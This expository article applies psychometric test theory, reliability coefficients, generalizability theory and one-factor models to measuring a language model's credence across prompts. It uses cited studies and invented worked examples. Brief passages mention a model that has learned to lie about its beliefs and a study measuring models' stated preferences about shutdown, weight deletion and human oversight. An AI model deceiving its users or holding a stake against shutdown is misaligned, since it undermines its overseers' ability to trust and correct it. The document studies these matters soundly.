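# Measuring a language model's credence with many prompts: test theory, factor analysis and item response models

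## Credences, prompts and the table of answers

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. Researchers who test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often attribute credences to the models too, because two models with the same test score may differ in how sure they are of their answers. But a model's apparent confidence in a claim changes with the wording and format of the question. One response to this problem comes from psychology, where researchers treat each test question as a fallible sign of a pupil's ability and use a statistical model to estimate that ability from the whole pattern of answers. For language models, the method uses prompts in place of test questions and estimates a degree of belief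 instead of an ability.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses several prompts to measure a model's credence that a certain patient has chronic kidney disease. The patient is 70, with no diabetes, no high blood pressure and a normal weight. One prompt asks the model to estimate the probability of the disease as a number. Another asks how likely the disease is and offers five answers, from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". A third offers a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he does not. An agent with credence p in the disease expects 2p − (1 − p) points from accepting, so an agent maximizing expected points should accept whenever p is above 1/3. Other researchers would ask "Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?" and, instead of using a written answer, look up the probability that the model assigns to "Yes"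 as the next word.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.04, writes "15%" as its verbalised confidence, picks "Somewhat unlikely" as its rating and accepts the bet, which implies a credence above 0.33. The rating has no agreed number. At most one of the other three answers can match the model's credence, and the answers don't show which.

Gaps this large do occur. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five open models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters exam questions with ten options each. Depending on the model, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. These models are small, and on easier benchmarks their stated confidence was calibrated about as well as their token-probability confidence, or better,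 so the size of the gap can't be used to predict how a frontier model would behave.

### From tokens to a proposition

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual methods into three groups, and illustrate them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take the reply, say 75%, at face value. Or the researcher can ask who directed the film a hundred times and count: 95 replies of "David Fincher" suggest a credence of about 0.95, and 40 such replies suggest about 0.4. The remaining method asks for a verdict, true or false, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.)

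Token probabilities seem to be the most direct evidence of a model's credence, because the network produces them before any random sampling. Deriving a credence in a proposition from the probabilities of tokens requires a rule, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They examine three such principles, and a made-up distribution shows how these differ. Asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", a model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.12 to equivalents such as "sure" and "absolutely", 0.08 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably", and 0.18 to words that do not answer the question.

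The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", here 0.50. It fails because "sure" affirms the proposition just as well, and there is no reason to ignore it. The additive principle therefore sums over all the affirmative tokens:

credence = P(Yes and equivalents) = 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62

Now the irrelevant words cause trouble. By the same rule the credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.08, and the two credences sum to 0.70 only because some probability went to tokens that express no view at all. The normalised principle removes those tokens by division:

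credence = P(Yes and equivalents) / [P(Yes and equivalents) + P(No and equivalents)] = 0.62 / 0.70 ≈ 0.89

Keeling and Street reject this one as well, because "probably", "unlikely" and "perhaps" also express attitudes to the proposition. If "Yes" counts because of what it means, these hedges should count too. But a probability of 0.12 on "probably" involves two scales, the token's probability and the degree of confidence the token expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to merge them.

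Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the same difficulty. They point out that a token probability concerns how likely a word is to come next in a text, not how strongly anyone believes a proposition. Their solution, the Minimal Assent Connection, still has the form of the normalised principle. The researcher asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and divides the probability of assent by the probability of assent or dissent. The definition deliberately excludes hedged answers. "I am quite sure that p" combines an assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state, and keeping the two separate lets a researcher check whether the comment fits the credence.

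That is a reasonable answer to the objection about hedges, but it can base a credence on two answers that the model would almost never give. A model that assigns probability 0.90 to "probably", 0.020 to "Yes" and 0.001 to "No" gets a credence of 0.95. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their definition to what they call revealed belief, since a model that had learned to lie would assent to things it did not believe. They do not require assent to "not p" to equal dissent from p, so the negated question gives a second measurement that may disagree with the original.

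Keeling and Street's last objection applies to every refinement of the formula. Models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. Any bridge principle that starts from one prompt therefore depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent prompts, even if that prompt is "Is it the case that p?"

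Stated probabilities avoid the problem of tokens, because "75%" already refers to a proposition. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, prefer them for a similar reason: training pushes token probabilities towards several conflicting targets, which only sometimes include the probability of an event in the world. Keeling and Street reply, in effect, that a stated number is a random draw, so a model may write 75% once and 90% the next time. Repeating the prompt shows how much the draws vary, but it does not address the effect of the wording. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses one symbol for the probability that a prompt elicits and another for the subjective belief. It then tests whether a nearly rational agent could hold the elicited probability as its belief and still act as the model does.

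Keeling and Street mention in a footnote that one might pool answers over equivalent wordings, but they add that this would need a theoretical reason to expect the pooled answers to reflect the credence. By 1979, Lindley, Tversky and Brown had treated people's stated probabilities as error-prone measurements of something more orderly underneath. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *State of the Art---Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, reviewed methods of eliciting probabilities from people. They treated these methods as psychological scaling, to be judged like other psychological tests by their reliability, internal consistency and validity.

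### Cases in rows, prompts in columns

In test theory, each answer is an indicator, a fallible measurement of an unobserved quantity called a latent variable. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, trace the idea to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence and state its core condition. If a latent variable underlies a set of observed variables, then the observed variables are statistically independent among cases with the same value of the latent variable. For prompts, this condition, called local independence, means that the bet and the five-point rating are associated only because both depend on the same degree of belief. Once that degree of belief is fixed, knowing whether the model took the bet does not help predict the rating.

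One patient is not enough to test this, because any disagreement among the four answers might come from a difference of scale between the prompts or from the prompts measuring different things. The test needs a table of answers, all from one language model, in which each row is a case (one proposition or situation) and each column is a prompt template (a fixed wording and answer format into which each case is inserted). The table below gives invented answers for four patients, where patient B is the man from the earlier example.

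| Patient | Probability of "Yes" | Stated probability | Five-point rating | Bet at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.05 | Very unlikely | Decline |
| B | 0.04 | 0.15 | Somewhat unlikely | Accept |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | Neither likely nor unlikely | Accept |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 | Somewhat likely | Accept |

The level of almost every credence differs between columns, but no two columns rank any two patients in opposite orders by probability of illness. One number per patient would reproduce the whole table if each column had its own rule for converting that number into an answer. Each rule needs an intercept, for the column's general tendency towards high or low answers, and a loading, for how strongly its answers depend on the latent variable. If the stated probabilities for A to D were 0.40, 0.05, 0.75 and 0.15 instead, no single number per patient would reproduce the table, whatever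 the intercepts and loadings.

So a gap in averages, such as the one Karmakar and Chatterjee found, does not by itself rule out a single credence. Disagreement about order is a more serious problem, and it also occurs. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the rank correlations between three formats for stating confidence were far below the study's preset standard of 0.60, and one was slightly negative.

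Real tables are larger. Smolin and Wilder used 500 patients and 16 outputs, and fitted their statistical model to each language model separately. Real tables also have missing entries. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's test of film-review sentiment, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure for only 0.2% of the items under one paraphrase of the task, but for most items under other wordings. An analyst who drops incomplete rows may therefore be selecting cases by how the model behaves on them.

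Probabilities are an awkward scale for rules of this kind because they stop at 0 and 1. Most of the statistical models therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Even odds give 0, a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches differences near the ends. Going from a probability of 0.50 to 0.51 raises the log-odds by about 0.04, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises them by about 0.70. A stated probability of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds, so Smolin and Wilder change such answers to 0.0001 and 0.9999 when they fit their model.

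Log-odds also make it plain how much a token probability owes to the settings of the software. A language model computes a raw score, x, for every token. It then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(x/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If only "Yes" and "No" are in play, the log-odds of "Yes" come to

[x(Yes) − x(No)] / T

A difference of 2 between the scores gives a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street regard 1, the usual value in training, as the only non-arbitrary setting. Changing the temperature stretches or shrinks the whole column without changing the order of the cases, and a loading can account for that sort of distortion.

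### One model or many

Item response theory, the branch of test theory for right-or-wrong answers and other categories, already has a large following in AI testing. There it usually serves another purpose. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. The models are the test-takers, the benchmark prompts are the items, and the latent variable is an ability, θ. The probability that a model passes an item is

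P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability near that difficulty. Three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77% of the variance in the models' abilities.

Those factors describe how models differ from one another. They do not show whether a single model's answers to different prompts correlate from case to case. Suppose many models answer two confidence prompts. Each model has its own general level of stated confidence, which shifts its answers to both prompts equally, and all other variation is noise that is independent between the prompts. Averaging each model's answers over many cases cancels the noise, so the two prompts correlate almost perfectly across models, and a factor analysis finds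 one strong factor. Within any single model the general level is constant, so the prompts have zero correlation across its cases. The reverse can also occur, with all models having the same average confidence while the answers to the two prompts rise and fall together within each model.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a check that amounts to half of this construction. For each of 25 models, it averaged the answers to each of 240 questionnaire items across repeated runs, which removed all variation between a model's runs. The same five factors reappeared almost unchanged, and the study concludes that they reflect differences between models.

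The same problem appears in human data. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. Across people, scores on such tasks show a strong general factor, the g of intelligence research. Across one person's days, that factor was much less prominent, and the pattern of correlations varied from person to person. Borsboom and colleagues had already argued in principle that we can learn almost nothing about any individual from a measurement model of differences between people. Applying such a model to an individual requires assuming that it has the same form within a person as between people. They considered that assumption untestable, because the test would require asking someone the same question repeatedly and erasing their memory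 of it each time.

That is easy with a language model, because a fresh conversation holds no trace of the last one. A researcher can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times, or apply every template to every case, without one answer influencing the next. The within-model table is therefore possible in practice as well as in theory. But part of the warning still holds. The rows of the table are cases, so a factor found in it describes how a model's answers differ from case to case, not the computation that produced any one answer.

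*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, an earlier design similar to the table of beliefs. It also takes one language model at a time and crosses prompt templates with test examples. The important difference is that each cell records whether the answer was correct (1) or wrong (0). In PromptEval's basic form, known as the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − β), where θ is the template's parameter and β is the difficulty of the example. PromptEval aims to save money, and it could estimate how accuracy is distributed over 100 templates on MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, for the price of running two.

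Scoring answers against a key removes the information about whether the model affirmed or denied each claim, which a study of credence needs. Suppose that a model affirms a false claim with probability 0.95 through every template. In PromptEval, that claim is a very difficult example, a row of zeros, much like a true claim that the model affirms with probability 0.05. In a table of beliefs, the two rows would be at opposite ends of the scale, at 0.95 and 0.05.

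## True scores and reliability: how much of an answer survives a change of prompt

The simplest way to turn a table of answers into one number per case is to average each row. Classical test theory, the oldest branch of test theory, describes what such an average measures. It starts from the equation

X = T + E

in which X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The names make T sound like the fact of the matter, but the definitions are much thinner. T is the expected value of X over repetitions of the measurement, and E is the remainder, X − T. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* calls this a "conveniently chosen mathematical definition". Errors average zero because they are deviations from an average, and no data could refute the equation.

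A language model's true score for a case is the model's average answer over all admissible prompts and repetitions. Someone has to decide which ones are admissible, and different decisions produce different true scores. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, repeats an illustration from Lord and Novick's 1968 textbook, in which a person has one true score when tested under good lighting, another under bad lighting, and a third under a random mixture of the two. Similarly, a model can have one true score for a patient over yes-or-no questions, another over bets, and a third over a mixture of both.

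The true score also depends on the scale. Patient B in the invented table had a token probability of 0.04 and a stated probability of 0.15. If those were the model's average answers to the only two admissible prompts, B's true score would be 0.095 on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale it would be −2.46, which converts back to a probability of 0.079.

Every set of numbers has an average, so the true score exists whether or not the answers reflect a single belief. Suppose a model's token probabilities depended on how common kidney disease is at the patient's age, and its bets depended on a general reluctance to risk points. Each patient would still have a true score. The scores could also be highly reliable, since reliability is only the share of the variance in observed scores that is due to true scores, var(T)/var(X). Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, illustrate this by adding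 up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. The total measures nothing in particular, but its reliability would be close to 1 because all three would come out nearly the same on a second measurement.

Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, objects that the classical model does not adequately represent the attribute researchers want to measure. High reliability can therefore show only that other admissible prompts would have given much the same number, not that the language model has a credence. That is still worth knowing before anyone quotes the number.

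### How alike the prompts must be

To estimate reliability from one table, a researcher has to assume something about how the prompts relate to each other. A prompt's true score for a case is the average answer over many repetitions of that prompt. Sijtsma and Pfadt define three relations between two prompts, from strictest to loosest. The last column gives an example of each.

| Relation | True score on the second prompt | Second prompt's log-odds if the first prompt's are −2, 0 and 2 |
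|---|---|---|
| Parallel | T, with equally variable answers | −2, 0, 2 |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | T + b | −1, 1, 3 |
| Congeneric | aT + b | 0, 1, 2 |

Psychometricians call the true score tau, and essentially tau-equivalent prompts are tau-equivalent if b is zero. The multiplier a is a ratio of two loadings. Prompts about credence will often be congeneric at best. For example, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", so even the same prompt read at two temperatures does not give tau-equivalent scores.

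Coefficient alpha, which Lee Cronbach popularised in 1951, estimates the reliability of the row totals from k prompts:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [sum of covariances between different prompts / variance of the row totals]

The sum counts each pair of prompts twice. Random errors on different prompts do not covary, so any covariance between prompts comes from the true scores. Alpha equals the reliability if the prompts are essentially tau-equivalent and is lower than the reliability otherwise.

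A high alpha also does not show that the items measure one thing, though many researchers take it as a sign that they do. In a survey that Ellis cites, 80% of 534 authors from leading journals drew the wrong inference about alpha. The coefficient depends on the average covariance, and very different patterns can have the same average. Take six prompts with equal variances. If every pair correlates at 0.36, alpha is 0.77. Alpha is also 0.77 if three of the prompts are yes-or-no questions that correlate at 0.9 with one another, the other three are bets that correlate at 0.9 with one another, and no question correlates with any bet. The average correlation is still 0.36, but the prompts measure two unrelated quantities.

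The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of prompts. Averaging k parallel prompts leaves the variance of the true scores alone and divides the error variance by k. If one prompt has reliability r, the average of k prompts therefore has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If one prompt has a reliability of 0.50, the average over four equally good prompts has a reliability of 0.80, and the average over nine has 0.90.

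### Splitting the error

Classical test theory puts every source of disagreement into E. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates them. If a researcher puts every case through every prompt template several times, each answer (in log-odds) is a sum:

answer = overall mean + case + prompt + case-by-prompt + repetition

The case effect is the signal, which is how far this case's true score lies above or below the mean. The prompt effect is how much a template raises or lowers the scores of all cases together. The case-by-prompt effect covers shifts specific to one combination of case and prompt. For example, a prompt framed as a bet might raise the model's apparent confidence about old patients and lower it about young ones. The repetition effect is the random variation that comes from sampling the model's answer.

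Suppose the variances are 1.0 for cases, 0.3 for prompts and 0.5 for case-by-prompt, and the researcher has repeated every prompt often enough to ignore the luck of the draw. For an average over n prompts there are two coefficients:

relative = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5/n)

absolute = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3/n + 0.5/n)

With one prompt the relative coefficient is 0.67 and the absolute one is 0.56. With four prompts they are 0.89 and 0.83.

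The relative coefficient leaves out the prompt effect because it cancels when the researcher only compares cases. A prompt that adds 1 to every log-odds keeps the patients in the same order. But a study of credence needs the absolute coefficient, because the probability itself matters as well as the order. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.27 to 0.50, which is enough to reverse the decision on the 2-to-1 bet, since the bet is worth taking only if the probability is above 1/3. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) also recommends the absolute coefficient for any score that researchers compare with a fixed threshold or across studies. In its data, where models from seven providers scored the same texts, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts.

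A measurement can have a high reliability coefficient and still be imprecise. In the worked example, the error for one prompt has a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89 log-odds. For a case whose true score is even odds, one standard deviation either way runs from a probability of 0.29 to 0.71. Averaging four prompts gives an absolute coefficient of 0.83, which would satisfy most psychologists, but the range still runs from 0.39 to 0.61.

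The coefficients also depend on the choice of cases. If the researcher replaced the patients with a mixture of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, the case variance might rise from 1.0 to 4.0. The absolute coefficient for one prompt would then rise from 0.56 to 0.83, even though the margin of error in log-odds would stay the same.

Classical theory usually treats the items of a test as fixed, while generalizability theory treats them as a random sample from a larger pool. Ellis explains that alpha estimates the relative coefficient if the items are a random sample. The estimate can be poor when there are few items. Ellis simulated 1,000 tests, each with five items drawn at random from a pool that measured two unrelated abilities. Alpha ranged from 0.16 to 0.75, even though each test had 10,000 simulated test-takers. A study with five prompts would have the same problem, and adding patients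 would not fix it. The random sample is also an idealisation, because nobody has a list of all admissible prompts to draw from.

### What repetition can't remove

If we add a repetition variance of 0.4 to the worked example, a single call to the model has an absolute coefficient of 0.45. Four calls with the same prompt raise it to 0.53, while one call with each of four different prompts raises it to 0.77. Repeating one prompt can't raise it above 0.56, no matter how many times, because every repetition contains the same prompt effect and the same case-by-prompt effect.

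Agreement between repetitions is therefore weak evidence of reliability, though it is the easiest kind to collect. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) asked four open models for conditional probabilities five times with the same prompt. The intraclass correlation, which measures how well the five answers agree case by case, was between 0.77 and 0.98 under the basic prompt. This is good agreement, but it covers only one wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from a fixed set of results. Selections were highly stable when a prompt was repeated, but they changed between two similar wordings. The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so some of that change may have been a reasonable response to a different request.

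The opposite mistake is to draw only one answer per case and prompt, which makes sampling noise inseparable from the case-by-prompt effect. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) tried 15 variations of a prompt with a single draw for each, so it treats its reliability figures as lower bounds.

*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) models a human judge's stated probability as a function of the judge's base confidence and a random error. As one judge gives more estimates, their average approaches that judge's expected response, which may be badly calibrated. When the estimates come from different judges with independent information, the average becomes more diagnostic of the truth as judges are added. Different prompts to one language model are closer to repeated questions to one judge, because all the answers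 come from the same network. Averaging them mainly shows what the model's answers have in common, though it may also improve accuracy.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, works through an example of how to choose those numbers. Kishore generated all the data artificially, so the results illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real models. Three models rate 120 written requests for politeness and tact, using four wordings of the same scoring guide and five runs of each. Agreement between runs of the same prompt and model is between 0.91 and 0.94. The relative coefficient for a single call is only 0.74 when the scores are meant to generalize across prompts and models as well.

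| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per request | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Adding models helps most here because the largest source of error is disagreement between models about particular requests. In a study of one model's credences, that disagreement counts as signal rather than error, since a model's credences may legitimately differ from those of other models. Kishore's variances then give a relative coefficient of 0.84 for one call, 0.90 for five runs of one prompt and 0.96 for four prompts run once each, so spreading calls over several prompts still improves reliability more than repeating one prompt.

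Kishore also made all the simulated models give higher ratings to longer requests, whatever the prompt. A bias that every prompt shares becomes part of the true score, so it *raises* the reliability, and Kishore could detect it only by comparing the ratings with human ones. Similarly, if every prompt about kidney disease made a model overrate the danger to old patients, the estimated credences would be wrong, but their measured reliability would be higher.

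### The share of the prompt in real data

Prompts that differ only in wording can account for very little of the variance in scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on a safety benchmark, where the choice of grading model mattered far more. On the MMLU exam questions, all the terms involving prompts together contributed 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

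Messing excluded the fifth wording under a rule that admissible prompts must keep the same answer format. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but a study of credence usually sets out to compare formats, such as a bet and a stated percentage, so the low figures don't apply to it. The figures are also shares of the variance of a benchmark's overall average, in which shifts peculiar to single questions largely cancel. A credence in one proposition isn't averaged over questions, so those shifts don't cancel.

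*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tests the robustness of confidence itself. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across rewordings that leave its answer the same. When the instructions for answering the question were reworded, verbalised confidence scored 0.99 on one set of questions and 0.98 on another. These scores are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that always wrote "90%" would get a perfect 1. Reliability depends on how the variation between prompts compares with the variation between cases. A score of 0.98 means a standard deviation of about 0.02 between prompts. If a model stated nearly the same confidence about everything, so that the true scores of the cases also had a standard deviation of 0.02, the absolute coefficient for one prompt would be only 0.50.

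Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, did compare the two kinds of variation, for personality questionnaires. They told 13 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer as one of five personas. They also wrote or collected five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols (1 to 5, A to E and so on), and ran all 3,125 combinations for every item. For each one they read off the probabilities of the five answer options and measured how far the distribution moved. Their main statistic is

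artifact share = A / (A + P)

where P is the variation that the choice of persona explains and A is the variation that the other four components explain, although none of those four should matter. For a substantial share of items the artifact share was above 50%, in some cases even at 14 billion parameters. On a questionnaire about dark personality traits, most models had a median between 80% and 100%. In most models, changes to the instruction or the option symbols moved the answers further than paraphrases of the persona or the item did.

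These figures cover only main effects, meaning the average shift a component causes across all other conditions. Such shifts lower an absolute coefficient, but a researcher who gave all five personas the same prompt could still rank them correctly. Shifts that differ between personas would also distort the ranking, and the analysis leaves them in a large unexplained remainder. The models are also small, and Schwager and colleagues leave open whether large closed models do better. The shares may be high because the short persona descriptions contained little information relevant to the traits.

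The closest work to a study of credence across formats measured stated preferences. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested eight models on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using five instruments with different formats and five repetitions. In the first, the model chose between two outcomes, and in the second it predicted its own choice. In the next two, the model could collect points at a rising cost, stated in numbers in one and in words in the other, and Hung recorded where it stopped. In the fifth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes. The variance split as follows.

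| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (the ranking that all models and instruments share) | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome (a model's own ranking) | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repetition | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Hung found that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's ranking from another's depends on the instrument. This is the three-way variance divided by all the model-specific variance, 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279). To check whether a small design could produce such a share by chance, Hung simulated 200 studies in which all five instruments measured the same preferences. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never went above 44.2%.

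Averaging over the five instruments and five repetitions gives a relative coefficient of

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

and a single instrument used once gives 0.051. Hung calculates that a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. The Spearman-Brown formula, solved for the number of times the researcher must lengthen the test, agrees:

[0.80 × (1 − 0.348)] / [0.348 × (1 − 0.80)] ≈ 7.5

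and 7.5 times five instruments is 37.5.

The figure of 38 holds only if the new instruments agree with one another about as well as the present five do on average, and that average combines very different correlations. Across outcomes, the forced choice and the predicted choice correlated at 0.99, and the two points games at 0.86, but the forced choice correlated with the points games at only 0.01 and −0.29. Adding thirty more versions of the forced choice would raise the apparent reliability without making the two groups agree any better. Hung warns that the negative correlation may come from a wording error in one of the points games, but the near-zero correlation involves the other game. Reliability also varied greatly by topic. The coefficient was 0.89 for attitudes to human oversight alone, but Hung found no stable difference between models for weight deletion, memory and two other outcomes.

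Hung's analysis needs an answer in every cell, so it excludes Claude, Llama and Hermes, which had missing answers, and uses the other five models. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every item that Hung could score. If models with unstable or unusual preferences are more likely to have missing answers, the remaining five are a biased sample.

The coefficient of 0.348 also concerns differences *between* models, so it leaves out the ranking of outcomes that the models share. For a single model's credences, the shared ranking counts as well, because a belief that other models hold is still that model's belief. Adding the outcome variance to the signal, and the instrument-by-outcome variance to the error, gives a relative coefficient of about 0.65 for a typical model in Hung's data, and about 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80. This coefficient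 still concerns only the order of the outcomes. Hung had to standardise the scores because a utility and an exchange rate have no common unit, and this removed every difference in level between instruments. Measuring a credence requires the absolute coefficient, which can't be calculated from these data and is never higher than the relative one.

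## The one-factor model and how to test it

Any table of answers has true scores, so true scores are no evidence that a language model has a credence. The one-factor model makes a claim that data can refute: one number per case accounts for everything the prompts have in common. For answers in log-odds, the equation is

y_ij = ν_j + λ_j f_i + e_ij

where y_ij is the answer to prompt j about case i. The factor f_i is the same for every prompt, and it is the candidate for a degree of belief about the case. The intercept ν_j and the loading λ_j belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case. The residual e_ij is the remainder, which averages zero and is unrelated to the factor. The model also assumes that the residuals of different prompts are unrelated to one another, and this assumption makes it testable.

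### Four prompts, six covariances

The covariance of two prompts measures how far their answers rise and fall together across the cases. Intercepts are constants, so they add nothing to it. The residuals are unrelated to the factor and to each other, so they add nothing either. That leaves

cov(y_j, y_k) = λ_j λ_k var(f)

Suppose four prompts have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. We set the factor's variance to 1 because the data can't determine its unit. The model then predicts these covariances.

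| | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Prompt 2 | | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Prompt 3 | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four prompts into two pairs. Multiplying the covariances of the two pairs gives

cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

cov(1,4) × cov(2,3) = 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24

Each of the three products contains every loading exactly once, so they are equal whatever the loadings are. Psychometricians call these equations the tetrad equalities. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces them to Spearman's work on school marks. He explained marks in classics, French, English and mathematics by one general factor and a specific factor for each subject.

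The covariances also reveal the loadings, although nobody observes the factor. For the first prompt,

λ₁² = cov(1,2) × cov(1,3) / cov(2,3) = 0.80 × 0.60 / 0.48 = 1.00

because the loadings of prompts 2 and 3 cancel. The first loading is therefore 1.0, and dividing the covariances in the top row by it gives the other three.

Suppose that prompts 3 and 4 are both bets, and that the shared format raises their covariance from 0.30 to 0.50. The first product rises to 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 while the other two stay at 0.24, so no set of four loadings can reproduce these covariances.

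The failure shows a problem with the pairing of prompts 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, but not which pair causes it. The same six covariances fit a model with loadings of 0.77, 0.62, 0.77 and 0.65 and an extra covariance of 0.32 between prompts 1 and 2. A third model, with one factor for each pair and a correlation of 0.77 between the factors, fits equally well. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) makes the general point that adding one link between two indicators to a one-factor model of four indicators makes it indistinguishable from models with two latent variables. A fifth prompt with a different format would help locate the problem. If the equalities hold for prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5 but fail when 3 and 4 appear together, the problem lies with 3 and 4.

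Three prompts are too few for this kind of test, because they give only six variances and covariances, and the model has six parameters to fit them (three loadings and three residual variances). Four prompts give ten variances and covariances for eight parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom. These correspond to the tetrad equalities, since any two of the three equalities imply the third. Sixteen prompts give 136 variances and covariances for 32 parameters, which leaves 104 degrees of freedom.

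Data from three prompts can still rule out a single factor in extreme cases. With a factor variance of 1, the product of the three covariances is λ₁²λ₂²λ₃², which can't be negative. *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models* (2015) gives this condition as one of several inequalities that the correlations must satisfy. The three confidence formats in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* had correlations of 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. Their product is negative, so a single factor can't produce them. This conclusion depends on the very small correlation of −0.069, though, and 13,121 of the 15,000 percentage answers were 90 or higher, so that format had little variation that could correlate with the others. The figures also combine five models, so they don't show how any one model's answers vary.

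### Why equal products may mislead

Prompts whose answers are uncorrelated pass the tetrad test, because all three products are then zero. The equalities are informative only if the loadings are clearly different from zero.

The three equalities can also hold when one prompt measures something different from the other three. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) shows that all three follow if the four indicators have one latent cause, but also if three indicators have one cause and the fourth has another, however the causes are related. Two causes with two indicators each imply exactly one equality. Suppose three yes-or-no questions measure a belief, while a bet measures a willingness to take risks that correlates with the belief at 0.5. The bet's covariances with the questions are then half as large as they would be if it measured the belief, and the one-factor model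 still fits, with the bet's loading halved. A researcher who wants to know whether bets and questions measure the same thing therefore needs at least two of each.

The test also can't distinguish a graded belief from a crude classification. *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models* explains that a latent variable with only two values gives correlations of the same form as a continuous one. So a language model that only sorted patients into "probably ill" and "probably healthy" would satisfy the equalities as well as one with a different credence for every patient.

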